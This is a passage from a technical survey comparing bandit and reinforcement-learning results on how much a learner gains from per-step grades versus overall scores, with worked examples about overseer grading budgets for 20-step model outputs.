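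Below, $K$ is the number of edges on a path, $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph, $N$ is the number of paths and $n$ is the number of rounds. The letter $m$ is again the number of queries. (In the protocol of Neu and Bartók, $m$ stood for what is now $K$, and $d$ for what is now $|E|$.) György and colleagues work with gains instead of losses, where an edge's gain $g_e$ is 1 minus its loss. If the learner gets a full set of step grades in every round, their algorithm runs as follows:

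1. Give every edge a weight of 1. A path's weight is the product of its edges' weights.
2. With a small probability $\gamma$, pick a path at random from a short list of *covering paths*, which together include every edge. Otherwise, pick a path with probability proportional to its weight.
3. For each edge, work out $q_e$, the probability that the path picked in step 2 includes it.
4. Estimate each edge's gain as $(g_e+\beta)/q_e$ if the edge is on the chosen path and $\beta/q_e$ if it isn't, where $\beta$ is a small constant.
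5. Multiply each edge's weight by $e^{\eta}$ raised to the power of its estimated gain, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The division by $q_e$ is importance weighting, applied to edges instead of whole paths. The covering paths keep $q_e$ from getting too small. In the 20-step example, two of them are enough, one that uses the first way of writing every step and one that uses the second, so $q_e$ is never below $\gamma/2$. Without them, an edge that did badly early on might almost never be on the chosen path, and its estimate would be enormous when it was. But covering paths sometimes require the learner to write an output that it has good reason to think is bad. *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations* (Kocák, Neu and colleagues, 2026; dates from 2014) avoids this by adding a small constant to the probability in the denominator, which biases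 the estimates slightly but keeps them from getting too large.

The constant $\beta$ is a bonus that raises estimated gains most for edges the learner rarely picks. Importance weighting makes the estimates right on average, and the bonus makes it unlikely that an edge's total estimated gain falls far below its true gain. György and colleagues need the bonus because their bound holds with high probability, not just on average.

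The algorithm never has to list the million paths, and its running time per round is proportional to the number of edges. Because a path's weight is the product of its edge weights, picking a path by weight in the 20-step example is the same as choosing between the two versions of each step separately, in proportion to their weights. Apart from the covering paths, the learner is therefore equivalent to 20 small learners, one for each step.

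### Querying whole paths

György and colleagues then limit the number of queries. Their motive is a network design in which small "smart" packets measure delays but carry no data, so measuring uses up bandwidth. After choosing a path, the learner flips the coin from label-efficient prediction, with probability $\varepsilon$ of heads, and sees the edge losses only on heads. Only the estimate in step 4 changes. On tails it is zero for every edge, and on heads it is

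$$\frac{g_e+\beta}{\varepsilon\, q_e}\ \text{ for edges on the path,}\qquad \frac{\beta}{\varepsilon\, q_e}\ \text{ for the rest.}$$

At the start of the 20-step example, $q_e$ is 1/2. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a graded correct step counts as 20 correct steps, because the learner had a 1 in 20 chance of writing that version and seeing its grade.

With a suitable $\varepsilon$, the learner makes at most $m$ queries with probability at least $1-\delta$, and its average regret per round is at most of order

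$$K\sqrt{\frac{|E|\ln(N/\delta)}{m}} .$$

The factor $K$ appears because a path can lose up to $K$ in one round. $|E|$ counts the separate quantities the learner must estimate. $N$ appears only inside a logarithm, so a million paths contribute a factor of about 14 under the square root. $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. As in label-efficient prediction, the number of rounds drops out.

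Each query here reveals every edge of the chosen path, which corresponds to grading every step of an output. A thousand queries on 20-step outputs therefore require 20,000 step grades. The result doesn't cover an overseer who grades only three steps of each output.

The constants are also large. For the 20-step example with $\delta = 0.05$ and an average of 1,000 queries, the more exact form of the bound is about 29 bad steps per output, which is more than the output's total number of steps. The bound drops below 20 at about 2,100 queries and below 1 at about 836,000. The running example's 110 hours are enough to grade 300 outputs fully, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a project of that size.

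The algorithms did better in a simulation than their bounds suggest. György and colleagues ran them for 10,000 rounds on a small graph with five stages and two edges per stage, though with feedback in every round. Losses were spread evenly from 0 to 1 on one side and from 0.32 to 1 on the other. All the algorithms, including ones that saw only path totals, had less regret than the bound for the algorithm that saw every edge. The algorithm that saw every edge did best in the simulation.

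### When the learner sees only the total

A learner that gets only an overall score, here the path's total loss, can still estimate the effect of single steps by comparing totals. For example, it can try a baseline output in some rounds and a version with only step 7 changed in others, then use the difference between the two average totals to estimate the effect of that change. The baseline and 20 such variants form a *basis*, meaning that the loss of any other path is a combination of theirs.

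With this simple basis, the loss of an output with all 20 steps changed is the sum of the 20 variants' losses minus 19 times the baseline's loss, so any error in the baseline's estimate is multiplied by 19. György and colleagues limit this problem by choosing a basis in which no path's loss is multiplied by more than 2. Their learner picks a random path from the basis in a small share of rounds and otherwise picks paths by weight.

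The bound on its average regret falls as $n^{-1/3}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ when the learner sees every edge of the path. Halving the bound therefore takes eight times as many rounds, instead of four times as many. The constants are again very large. In the 20-step example, the bound drops below 20 per output only after about 500 trillion rounds.

György and colleagues left open whether a learner that sees only totals could reach the $n^{-1/2}$ rate without a bound that grows exponentially with the size of the graph. *Combinatorial Bandits Revisited* (Combes, Talebi and colleagues, 2015) lists several algorithms that do so and adds one that needs less computation on some problems. The $n^{-1/3}$ rate was therefore a limitation of the earlier methods, and overall scores are more informative than that rate suggests.

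### How much each kind of feedback is worth

Wen (2025), in *Adversarial Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Graph Feedback*, collects the best possible rates for the three standard kinds of feedback. They describe total regret in the worst case, without constants and logarithmic factors:

| Feedback in every round | What the learner sees | Regret | With 20 steps and 40 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | All edges, chosen or not | $K\sqrt n$ | $20\sqrt n$ |
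| Semi-bandit | Every edge of the chosen path | $\sqrt{K\lvert E\rvert n}$ | $28\sqrt n$ |
| Bandit | The path's total | $\sqrt{K^3\lvert E\rvert n}$ | $566\sqrt n$ |

We can check the first two rates with the 20-step example. Each step is a separate choice between two options, with regret of order $\sqrt n$ if the learner sees both losses and $\sqrt{2n}$ if it sees only one. Over twenty steps, these add up to $20\sqrt n$ and $20\sqrt{2n} \approx 28\sqrt n$.

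Replacing step grades with an overall score multiplies the regret by $K$, here 20. The learner then sees the loss of step 7, for example, only mixed with the losses of the 19 other steps. In the worst case, those losses rise and fall together, so the noise is about 20 times as large as the effect the learner is looking for, and the learner needs about 400 times as many rounds. If the other steps vary independently, much of the noise cancels and the gap between the two kinds of feedback is smaller.

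These rates also show that the bound of György and colleagues can be improved. With feedback in every round, their bound is of order $K\sqrt{|E|\,n\ln N}$, or about $471\sqrt n$ in the example. Neu and Bartók list a later method with a bound of order $\sqrt{K|E|n}$. Adding the coin to such a method should multiply its bound by $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, as it does in label-efficient prediction. The average regret would then be of order $\sqrt{K|E|/m}$. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.9 bad steps per output for 1,000 queries and 1.6 for 300. This is an extrapolation from the two results, not a published theorem.

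Regret grows much more slowly if each edge's losses come from a fixed distribution. Combes and colleagues give a semi-bandit algorithm for that case with regret of order $\sqrt K\,|E|\ln n/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best path and the second best. The algorithm assumes that losses on different edges are independent, but losses on steps in the same argument often aren't.

### Between semi-bandit and full information

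Sometimes a grade for one step also settles the grade of a step that the model didn't write. Wen's example is an auction that announces the winning bid, which lets a bidder work out what any higher bid would have earned. He describes such links with a second graph, in which an arrow from one component to another means that seeing the first component's loss also reveals the second's. The best possible regret is then, up to logarithmic factors,

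$$K\sqrt n + \sqrt{\alpha K n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the *independence number*, the size of the largest set of components in which none reveals another. With no links between components, $\alpha$ equals $|E|$ and the formula gives the semi-bandit rate. If every component reveals every other, $\alpha$ is 1 and it gives the full-information rate.

If exactly one of the two versions of each step is right, a grade for either version reveals the other's grade, so $\alpha$ falls from 40 to 20 and the second term falls to $20\sqrt n$. This is the full-information rate, as it should be, since a fully graded output would reveal all 40 losses. If this holds for only half the steps, $\alpha$ is 30 and the second term is about $24\sqrt n$.

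Kocák and colleagues had studied the same kind of feedback and proved a bound of order $K^{3/2}\sqrt{\alpha n}$, which can be $K$ times as large as Wen's. Wen's improvement requires the learner to randomise so that picking one component never makes another more likely, which spreads out the chosen set and reveals more. He proves that the standard algorithm, which ignores this condition, does worse. In the 20-step example, picking each step independently meets the condition. However, his main result is for a learner that may pick any $K$ components, which most graphs don't allow.

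Semi-bandit feedback gives the learner a grade for every step it takes. Side information of this kind adds to those grades, while an overseer who skips steps provides fewer of them.

### Grading only some of the chosen steps

Several papers study learners that see only part of what they chose, but the reasons for the missing feedback differ.

Grant, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits with Filtered Feedback*, model a searcher who picks which cells of an area to patrol. The searcher detects each object in a patrolled cell only with some probability, which falls as the patrol covers more cells. An overseer skimming a long output is in a similar position. If the searcher knows the detection probabilities, it can correct for them, and its regret grows only as $\ln n$. But the searcher can't request a closer look at one cell, and its reward counts only the objects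 it finds, whereas errors that an overseer misses through careless reading still matter.

*Partial Bandit and Semi-Bandit* (Letard, Amghar and colleagues, 2020) studies a problem closer to the overseer's. Its system recommends several items at a time, for example services aboard a boat, and asks users to rate only as many as they have patience for. The paper compares three ways of picking the items to rate: those with the highest expected reward, those with the fewest ratings so far, and a random selection. It reports that, over runs longer than 10,000 rounds, ratings for as few as 20% of the items gave accuracy similar to that of standard methods.

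That is encouraging for partial grading, but the evidence is experimental. The method doesn't divide a rating by the probability of asking for it, and it credits items with the combined rating of the rated set. An item can therefore get credit for good items rated alongside it, much as a bad step can get credit when an overseer approves the whole output. The items also recur, so the system has many chances to correct a mistake.

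Letard and colleagues also list earlier methods that use partial feedback, but their descriptions need checking. They describe *Asymptotically Optimal Algorithms for Budgeted Multiple Play Bandits* (2016) as using feedback on a random subset of the chosen options, whereas its introduction describes a learner that sees the reward of every chosen option.

In other results, the learner can make separate observations, but outputs aren't divided into steps. The earlier bound for consulting only some of the experts in each round comes from *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer, 2013). In that setting, the learner follows only one of the experts, whereas every step of an output counts towards its loss.

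*Learning on the Edge* (Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that picks one option per round. Each possible observation succeeds or fails at random with its own probability, which the learner needn't know in advance. If choosing an option reveals only that option's loss, and does so with probability $\varepsilon$, the paper's bound is of order $\sqrt{An/\varepsilon}$ for $A$ options, ignoring logarithms.

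This bound applies to the 20-step example if we treat it as 20 unrelated problems with two options each. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, regret is then of order $\sqrt{20n}$ per step and about $89\sqrt n$ for the whole output, compared with $28\sqrt n$ when the overseer grades everything. The split works because any version of one step can go with any version of the others, which isn't true in a general graph, where an early step limits what can follow. None of these papers gives an algorithm, with a regret bound, for requesting grades on single edges of a path in a general graph. One may exist elsewhere, since the literature on combinatorial bandits is large.

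### One coin per output or one coin per step

We can compare the noise in the two kinds of estimate even without a general theorem. The comparison below is an original calculation, not a published result.

Let the steps of a finished output have losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$. If the overseer flips one coin for the whole output and grades all of it on heads, the importance-weighted estimate of the total is $\sum\ell_k/\varepsilon$ on heads and 0 on tails. If the overseer flips a separate coin for each step, the estimate is the sum of $\ell_k/\varepsilon$ over the steps that come up heads. Both are right on average, with variances

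$$\left(\tfrac1\varepsilon-1\right)\Big(\sum_k \ell_k\Big)^2 \quad\text{(one coin)},\qquad \left(\tfrac1\varepsilon-1\right)\sum_k \ell_k^2 \quad\text{(separate coins)}.$$

Suppose a 20-step output has four bad steps, and each step has a chance $\varepsilon = 0.1$ of being graded. If one coin flip decides whether to grade the whole output, the estimate of the number of bad steps is 40 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 9 × 16 = 144. If each step gets its own coin flip, the estimate is ten times the number of bad steps graded, and its variance is 9 × 4 = 36. Separate flips give a less noisy estimate because each bad step is graded or skipped independently of the others.

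So far both methods grade two steps per output on average, but they don't take the same time. In the running example, the overseer needs 2 minutes to read an output and 1 minute to grade each step. With separate coins, at least one step comes up heads in 88% of outputs, and the overseer has to read all of those. The average cost is 2 × 0.88 + 2, or about 3.76 minutes per output. For the same cost, the overseer could fully grade 17.1% of outputs instead of 10%, which lowers the variance of the one-coin method:

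| Bad steps out of 20 | One coin, 10% chance | One coin, 17.1% chance (same cost as separate coins) | Separate coins, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.9 | 9 |
| 2 | 36 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 144 | 78 | 36 |
| 10 | 900 | 486 | 90 |

For the same grading time, grading whole outputs is better than flipping a separate coin for each step when an output has one bad step, about as good when it has two, and worse when it has more. If reading an output took 10 minutes instead of 2, separate coins would be better only for outputs with more than five bad steps.

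As with slowly changing losses, guessing the losses in advance reduces the noise. Suppose the learner guesses a loss of 0.2 for every step, for a total of 4, and the output has six bad steps. At equal cost, the variance is about 19 for grading whole outputs and 40 for grading steps separately. Grading whole outputs is now better, even with six bad steps, because the guesses that were too high and too low partly cancel in the total. Grading steps separately keeps its advantage only if the learner has no good guess or if its guesses for most steps are wrong in the same direction.

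Some learners are also unaffected by the variance of the total. If the 20 steps are 20 separate choices and the environment fixes the losses in advance, each step can have its own small learner that needs only that step's grades. Its expected regret depends on the chance that its step is graded, not on whether other steps are graded in the same round. For the same cost, that chance is 17.1% when grading whole outputs and 10% when grading separate steps. Since regret bounds scale as $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, whole-output grading lowers them by a factor of about 1.3. The variance of the total does matter when the learner has to compare complete outputs, or when a developer uses the total as a single reward in training.

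All of this gives every step the same chance of being graded. Grading steps more often where errors are likely raises further questions about how to divide a limited number of grades.

### Steps that never come up again

Packets in a network travel over the same links repeatedly, but a language model seldom writes the same step twice. If an algorithm lowers the weight of the faulty rearrangement in the class-average problem, it has learned about only one line of one problem, and that line may never appear again.

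The bounds reflect this through $|E|$, the number of edges. If a model faces 10,000 different problems, each with 20 steps and 50 plausible versions of every step, there are 10 million edges. Even with the best semi-bandit rate, $\sqrt{K|E|/m}$, reducing average regret to about one bad step per output would take around 200 million fully graded outputs. Fifty versions is probably low if different wordings count separately.

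The graph also has to allow for steps whose quality depends on earlier ones. One could give each version of a step a separate edge for every possible sequence of earlier steps. The graph then becomes a tree, and with two versions of each of 20 steps it has 2,097,150 edges. Outputs share no edges after they diverge, so the learner loses most of the benefit of grading steps. If a step's quality depends only on the step just before it, 78 edges are enough, but that assumption can fail in a proof, where an error can matter many lines later.

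The probability of writing a given step, $q_e$, is also hard to work out. A model can compute the probability of an exact string of text, but the same step can be worded in many ways and follow many different lines. Neu and Bartók estimate $1/q_e$ by sampling. The learner draws new outputs until the step appears again and counts the draws. For a step with probability 1/4, this takes four draws on average. They cap the number of draws to keep the time finite, which biases the estimates slightly. The method suits options that recur often, but for a step that the model writes once in a billion outputs, almost every count would reach the cap.

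A grade is useful later only if it changes what the learner expects of other steps. *Efficient Learning in Large-Scale Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2014) shows how this works in the simplest case. Each component has a list of $d$ features, and its expected payoff is a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for all components. The learner therefore estimates $d$ weights instead of one number per component. It can also predict the payoff of a component it has never seen and measure the uncertainty of that prediction, which is larger when the component's features are unlike those of earlier components.

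For written steps, the features might record whether a step rearranges an expression, divides two numbers or cites a theorem. A bad grade for the faulty rearrangement would then lower the prediction for other rearrangements. This helps only if the features separate good rearrangements from bad ones, and "rearranges an expression" doesn't. A process reward model learns its own features from the text, which makes it far more flexible, but the linear theory doesn't apply to it. The number of grades it needs depends on how well it generalises from graded steps to new ones, and can't be calculated by counting edges.

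If an overseer grades each step with a known probability, importance weighting the grades still gives an estimate of the model's current error rate that is right on average, even if no step ever recurs. But the learner needs some way of generalising to use that estimate to produce better steps.

A developer could choose edges that recur across problems, such as "check the answer by substitution" or "set up an equation first". With five methods at each of 20 stages, the graph has the same 100 edges for every problem, and "the best fixed path" means the best fixed sequence of methods. The grades measure how well a method does on average, but they can't distinguish a careful substitution from a careless one, because both are the same edge.

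## When does one overall score teach as much as a grade for every step?

In the worst-case rates for 20-step outputs, a learner that sees only the total loss has 20 times the regret of one that sees every step's loss. Those rates assume that the losses can change from round to round in whatever way is worst for the learner. If each step has a fixed quality that the learner can discover, overall scores can be nearly as good as step grades or exponentially worse, depending on the other assumptions.

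The results come from the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a learner moves through a series of *states*, takes an *action* in each and receives a *reward* for it. For a model writing a proof, an action is the next step, and the state is everything in the work so far that affects the remaining steps. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as a language model with its current weights. The *horizon*, $H$, is the number of steps. Higher rewards are better, unlike the losses used so far.

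### Filling in step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a learner that has a fixed collection of finished outputs, each with only a total reward. They convert it into data with step rewards:

1. Split the outputs into two halves.
2. On the first half, search a given class of reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals.
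3. Use that function to fill in a reward for every step in the second half.
4. Give the second half to any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

For example, if outputs with a certain rearrangement score one point lower in total than otherwise similar outputs, the second stage attributes the difference to the rearrangement.

Suppose there are $n$ outputs and $|\mathcal R|$ candidate reward functions, one of which is the true one, and that totals lie between 0 and 1. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted function's estimate of any policy's average total is wrong by at most a constant times

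$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

$C$ measures how well the data cover the policy. For a fixed $C$, the number of overall scores needed grows as $H^3$, where $H$ is the horizon. Earlier analyses of learning from overall scores had a factor that could grow exponentially with $H$.

### Coverage

An overseer's scores for one model's outputs help to improve a second model only if the first model sometimes does what the second one does. *Coverage* makes this precise. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and let $d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ be the same probability for the reference policy that produced the data. Then

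$$C = \max_{s,a}\ \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)} .$$

Suppose an output has 20 steps, each with two possible versions. The reference policy picks either version with equal probability, and the new policy always writes the better one. If the state is the position in the output, the reference policy takes each of the new policy's actions half the time, so $C$ is 2. The same ratio for complete outputs is $2^{20}$, because the reference policy writes the new policy's output about once in a million tries.

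Each total belongs to a whole output, so the obvious analysis uses the million. Jia and colleagues show that the 2 is enough. In the worst case, a learner with step rewards also needs a number of outputs proportional to $C$, so the need for coverage doesn't come from using totals.

### Why cancelling errors do little harm

It isn't obvious that an overall score should be enough. A fitted reward function could score step 3 too high by 0.3 and step 12 too low by 0.3, and still get every total in the data right. A new policy might then trigger the first error more often without the second, so the two would no longer cancel.

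The proof rules this out using the *Markov property*, which means that once we know the current state, how the learner got there has no bearing on what happens next. Fix a state $s$ in the middle of the output and consider all the reference outputs that pass through it. The fitted function's error on the part before $s$ is then independent of its error on the part after $s$, so their variances add:

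$$\text{Var}(\text{total error}\mid s)=\text{Var}(\text{error before } s\mid s)+\text{Var}(\text{error after } s\mid s).$$

If the total error is small, both terms on the right must be small at any state $s$ that the reference policy visits often. All routes to $s$ therefore accumulate about the same error, and all routes onward cancel it. A new policy that enters $s$ by one route and leaves by another still has a total error near zero.

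This can fail at states that the reference policy rarely visits. But the new policy visits those states at most $C$ times as often, so they stay rare if $C$ is small. Adding up over the steps shows that the mean squared error on the new policy's outputs is at most about $H^3C$ times that on the reference outputs.

The argument also shows that the filled-in step rewards needn't be right. A function that is always 0.3 too high at step 3 and 0.3 too low at step 12 still works for choosing between policies, but it would be poor at showing a person where a proof went wrong. The equivalence therefore holds for training a policy, and totals give no such guarantee to an overseer who wants to locate errors.

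### How large is a polynomial factor?

The theorem doesn't show that an overall score is worth as much as 20 step grades. For $H=20$, the factor $H^3$ is 8,000, although learning from step rewards would also depend on the horizon to some extent. Suppose $C=2$, $\delta=0.05$, the constant is 1, and there are 1,000 candidate reward functions. With the running example's 1,100 overall scores, the bound is about 12, on a scale where no total exceeds 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 16 million overall scores. As with the routing bounds, actual performance may be far better, but a developer with 110 hours of overseer time can't use the theorem to decide which kind of grade to collect.

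The last stage could produce any of the policies under consideration, so the data have to cover all of them. Jia and colleagues also give a pessimistic variant, which assumes the worst about actions with little data. For this variant, the data need to cover only the best policy.

The overall score also has to be the sum of the step rewards, and many scores aren't. The candidate reward functions have to include the true one, or something close to it.

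### Thumbs up or down for each segment

A thumbs up or down is about the simplest score an overseer can give. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) ask how much it helps to collect several of these per output. They divide each output into $m$ equal segments, so $m=1$ means one overall score and $m=H$ means a grade for every step. Each step has a fixed expected reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. If the rewards in a segment add up to $x$, the overseer gives it a thumbs up with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. This *sigmoid* function is steep near $x=0$ and almost flat far from it.

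Their algorithm's regret bound contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

and their lower bound shows that, over a long enough run, no algorithm can avoid a factor very close to it. For $H=20$ and $r_{\max}=0.5$, it is 148 with one thumbs up or down for the whole output. Total regret in these bounds grows with the square root of the number of outputs, so the average per output falls with the square root, and making up for a factor of 148 in that average takes about 22,000 times as many outputs.

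The flat ends of the sigmoid are to blame. Suppose every step in an output is as good as possible, and then one of them goes from $+0.5$ to $-0.5$, which lowers the total for its segment by 1:

| Segments | Total for the affected segment | Chance of a thumbs up | Exponential factor | Factor × $\sqrt m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 → 9 | 99.995% → 99.988% | 148 | 148 |
| 2 | 5 → 4 | 99.3% → 98.2% | 12 | 17 |
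| 5 | 2 → 1 | 88% → 73% | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1 → 0 | 73% → 50% | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 0.5 → −0.5 | 62% → 38% | 1.3 | 5.7 |

If the overseer gives one verdict on the whole output, the bad step raises the rate of thumbs down from one in 22,000 to one in 8,100, so the overseer would have to judge thousands of outputs to notice. If the output is split into 20 segments and each gets its own verdict, the bad step changes the verdict on its segment about a quarter of the time.

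The lower bound also contains a factor of $\sqrt m$, because splitting an output into more pieces makes each verdict depend on less of the output. The product in the last column, which matters for a budget, falls from 148 to about 6 when going from one verdict to five, and barely changes from five to 20. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from the first few splits, though a lower bound can't prove that five verdicts are as good as 20. Du and colleagues leave unequal segments for future work.

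In a simulation with 100-step episodes, nine states and five actions, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments increased, especially from 1 to 20.

Overall scores also change little with each fix when outputs are bad. In the earlier model of a noisy thumbs up, an output with four errors gets a thumbs up once in 22,000 times, and one with three errors gets it once in 1,100. A learner that fixes one of its four errors will therefore see almost no change in its scores.

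Jia and colleagues extend their equivalence result to overseers who compare two outputs, where the chance of preferring one is a sigmoid of the difference in their totals. Their bound then has a factor of $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total, so the factor depends more on the range of the totals than on the number of steps. It is about 7 if $V$ is 1, and about 485 million if $V$ is 10. In practice, comparing two outputs of similar quality keeps the difference near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. This is a good reason to ask for comparisons when nearly all outputs would get the same verdict.

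### When the score is a sum

If the overseer instead reports a noisy sum of the rewards in each segment, the exponential factor disappears. For $K$ outputs, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, Du and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret of order $|S||A|\sqrt{HK}$ and a lower bound of order $\sqrt{|S||A|HK}$, apart from logarithms and terms that don't grow with $K$. Neither bound depends on $m$, and they conclude that the best possible regret, as a function of $H$ and $m$, is the same for one total as for a grade at every step. More segments give the learner more observations, but each one covers less of the output, and in their analysis the two effects cancel.

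I would read this conclusion with some care, because the two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{|S||A|}$ and so do not rule out an effect of $m$ up to that size.

Suppose each of the 20 steps in the running example is a separate choice between two versions, and each step grade has independent noise with variance 1. A total then has noise with variance 20, so measuring the effect of changing step 7 takes 20 times as many outputs with totals as with step grades. That would multiply regret by about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5. This is consistent with the published bounds, since $\sqrt{|S||A|}$ is 6.3 with 20 positions and two versions at each.

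The cancellation works best when the same action recurs many times within an output, since a total over 30 repeats of one action is as informative about it as 30 separate grades. Du and colleagues' simulation of summed feedback had this kind of repetition, with 100-step episodes and only three states, and regret fell only slightly as $m$ increased. The calculation also assumes that the noise in a total grows with each step. If an overseer could judge a whole output's total as precisely as a single step, the factor of 20 would disappear.

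### A claimed advantage of n/ln n

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) considers training a verifier rather than a policy. The verifier reads a chain of $n$ steps and judges whether it reaches the right answer. Guo claims that a verifier needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples to learn from final answers as to learn from step grades.

The argument uses $n$ imaginary models that get the right answer equally often. Each has one weak step, where its error rate is twice the usual, and slightly lower error rates elsewhere to compensate. Step grades reveal the weak step directly. A learner that sees only whether the answers are right has to search $n$ places for it, though Guo argues that the answers provide just enough information to shorten the search from $n$ to $n/\ln n$. The advantage of step grades requires *chain non-redundancy*,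 meaning that different models can reach the same answers through different steps. Most real models presumably meet this condition.

The thesis gives an advantage of 6.7 times for 20 steps and in one passage describes this as measured, but the figure is the value of the formula, $20/\ln 20$. The measured advantage is 4.8 ± 0.3 times, for solutions averaging 14.3 steps on MATH, a set of competition problems. The formula predicts 5.4 for that length, or 4.1 after allowing for errors in the step labels. The agreement is reasonable, but a measurement at one length can't show how the advantage grows with length, and a constant advantage of five would fit equally well.

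The proof has more serious problems. With $T$ examples, the thesis bounds the error with step grades at no more than a constant times $n\ln(T/n)/T$, and the error with final answers at no less than the same constant times $n\ln T/T$. For 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the ratio of these bounds is about 1.5, well short of the 6.7 given by $n/\ln n$. The fuller proof in the appendix tries to show a different ratio, $T/\log T$, which depends on the number of examples instead of the number of steps. Its bounds establish only that the error with final answers is at least a constant times $1/\log T$ of the error with step grades, which could be true even if final answers were the better feedback. The $n/\ln n$ rate is therefore best treated as a conjecture supported by one measurement.

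If it turns out to be right, it won't conflict with the equivalence, because Jia and colleagues allow a gap polynomial in the horizon, and $n/\ln n$ is smaller than $n$.

### Learners that choose what to try

A learner that produces its own outputs can look for informative ones, but it can also fail to try something important. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies this case using *coverability* instead of coverage by an existing data set. Coverability is the coverage that the best possible data set would provide for all the policies under consideration. If coverability is $C_{\text{cov}}$ and $d$ measures the complexity of the candidate functions, the paper's algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after about $C_{\text{cov}}\,dH^3/\varepsilon^2$ outputs, each graded only with a total score. This number is within a factor of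 about $H$ of those in comparable guarantees for step rewards. The same bound holds when the overseer compares outputs instead of scoring them, apart from a factor that depends on how sharply the overseer distinguishes them.

The recipe of filling in step rewards first and learning from them afterwards can fail here. Chen and colleagues give an example with two steps, in which only the second offers a real choice. Two reward functions are possible:

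| | First step | Second step, option A | Second step, option B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Rival explanation | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A learner that has tried only B can't tell the two explanations apart, because both predict a total of 0.39 for B. If it adopts the rival explanation, it predicts a lower total for A and keeps choosing B forever. A single output with A would expose the mistake, and a data set that covered both options would include one. Chen and colleagues' algorithm avoids getting stuck on B by choosing the reward function and the policy together, favoring explanations that predict a high total. Both explanations fit the data, but the true one predicts 0.40 for A, so the learner tries A.

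### An exponential gap

Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem where learning from totals takes exponentially more tries than learning from step rewards. The learner first picks one of many directions in a $d$-dimensional space, and one hidden direction is the best. The closer the pick is to the hidden direction, the higher the reward for the first step and the lower the reward for the second. The learner can use either reward alone to tell whether it is getting closer, and the number of tries it needs grows only as $d^2$. The two effects cancel in the total. Every wrong direction has an expected total of 2/3 and the right one has 7/9, so the learner can only try directions one by one. The construction allows up to $1.5^{d/2}$ directions, about 58 for $d=20$ and over 600 million for $d=100$.

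This is consistent with the positive result, because coverability is at least the number of directions, and no data set can cover hundreds of millions of alternatives well. Step rewards avoid this problem because they follow a simple pattern, so the learner can generalize to directions it has never tried.

Such exact cancellation is contrived, but pass-or-fail scores produce a similar problem without it. Suppose one of the two versions of each step is right, and an output passes only if all 20 steps are right. A learner that guesses passes about once in a million outputs, whereas a grade for every step of a single output would show it the right version of each. Giving the whole reward at the last step turns the score into a sum of step rewards, but the state then has to record whether all the earlier steps were right. The guessing policy almost never reaches the last step with all of them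 right, so coverage fails.

### Restarting from the middle

A learner can also get step grades from overall scores by returning to a point in an output and finishing the output several times from there. The average total over these attempts estimates the *value* of that point, which is the policy's expected reward from there on. The *advantage* of a step is how much taking it changes the policy's expected total reward. Jia and colleagues prove that training with any policy's advantages as step rewards leads to the same best policy as training on the true rewards. When a model only adds text, this follows because the advantages along an output add up to its total reward minus the value at the start, which is the same for every output on the same problem.

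They also show that using the values themselves as rewards can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose option L earns nothing now and 0.6 at the next step, while option R earns 1 now and nothing later. The values along L are 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, and those along R are 1 and 0, which add up to 1. A learner that adds up the values counts L's later reward twice, so it chooses L even though R earns more.

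Restarting eight times from each step of a 20-step output requires 160 overall scores. A program with an answer key can easily produce that many, but an overseer who spends 6 minutes on each would need 16 hours for one output.

### Which of these results apply to language models?

Jia and colleagues' equivalence depends on different outputs passing through the same states. In the usual description of a language model, the state is the entire text so far, so two outputs that differ at step 3 never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, in this case, coverage of steps amounts to coverage of whole outputs. In the coin-flip example, $C$ rises from 2 back to a million.

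The result is still useful when training changes the model only a little. Suppose the reference model writes the right version of each step 90% of the time and the new model 95% of the time. The largest ratio for a 20-step output is $(0.95/0.9)^{20}$, or about 2.9, which is good coverage. For 200 steps it is about 50,000. Developers can keep the ratio down by training in small updates and collecting new outputs after each one. Coverage may be better for agents than for models writing proofs, because many different histories can leave the same files on a computer, and the agent's best next step may depend mainly on those files.

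A bigger obstacle is that overall scores in mathematics and programming usually come from an answer key or a test suite and are pass or fail, so results about sums don't apply directly. How much a pass-or-fail score teaches depends on how often the model passes. If each of 20 steps is right 95% of the time, independently, 36% of outputs pass, and the learner has plenty of passes and failures to compare. At 80% per step, only about 1% pass, and at 50%, about one in a million. The case for grading steps, or at least a few segments, is therefore strongest on problems that the model almost always fails. There is a similar case for step grades when an overseer approves almost everything, because the sigmoid is flat there.

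## If only a few steps can be graded, which positions should they be?

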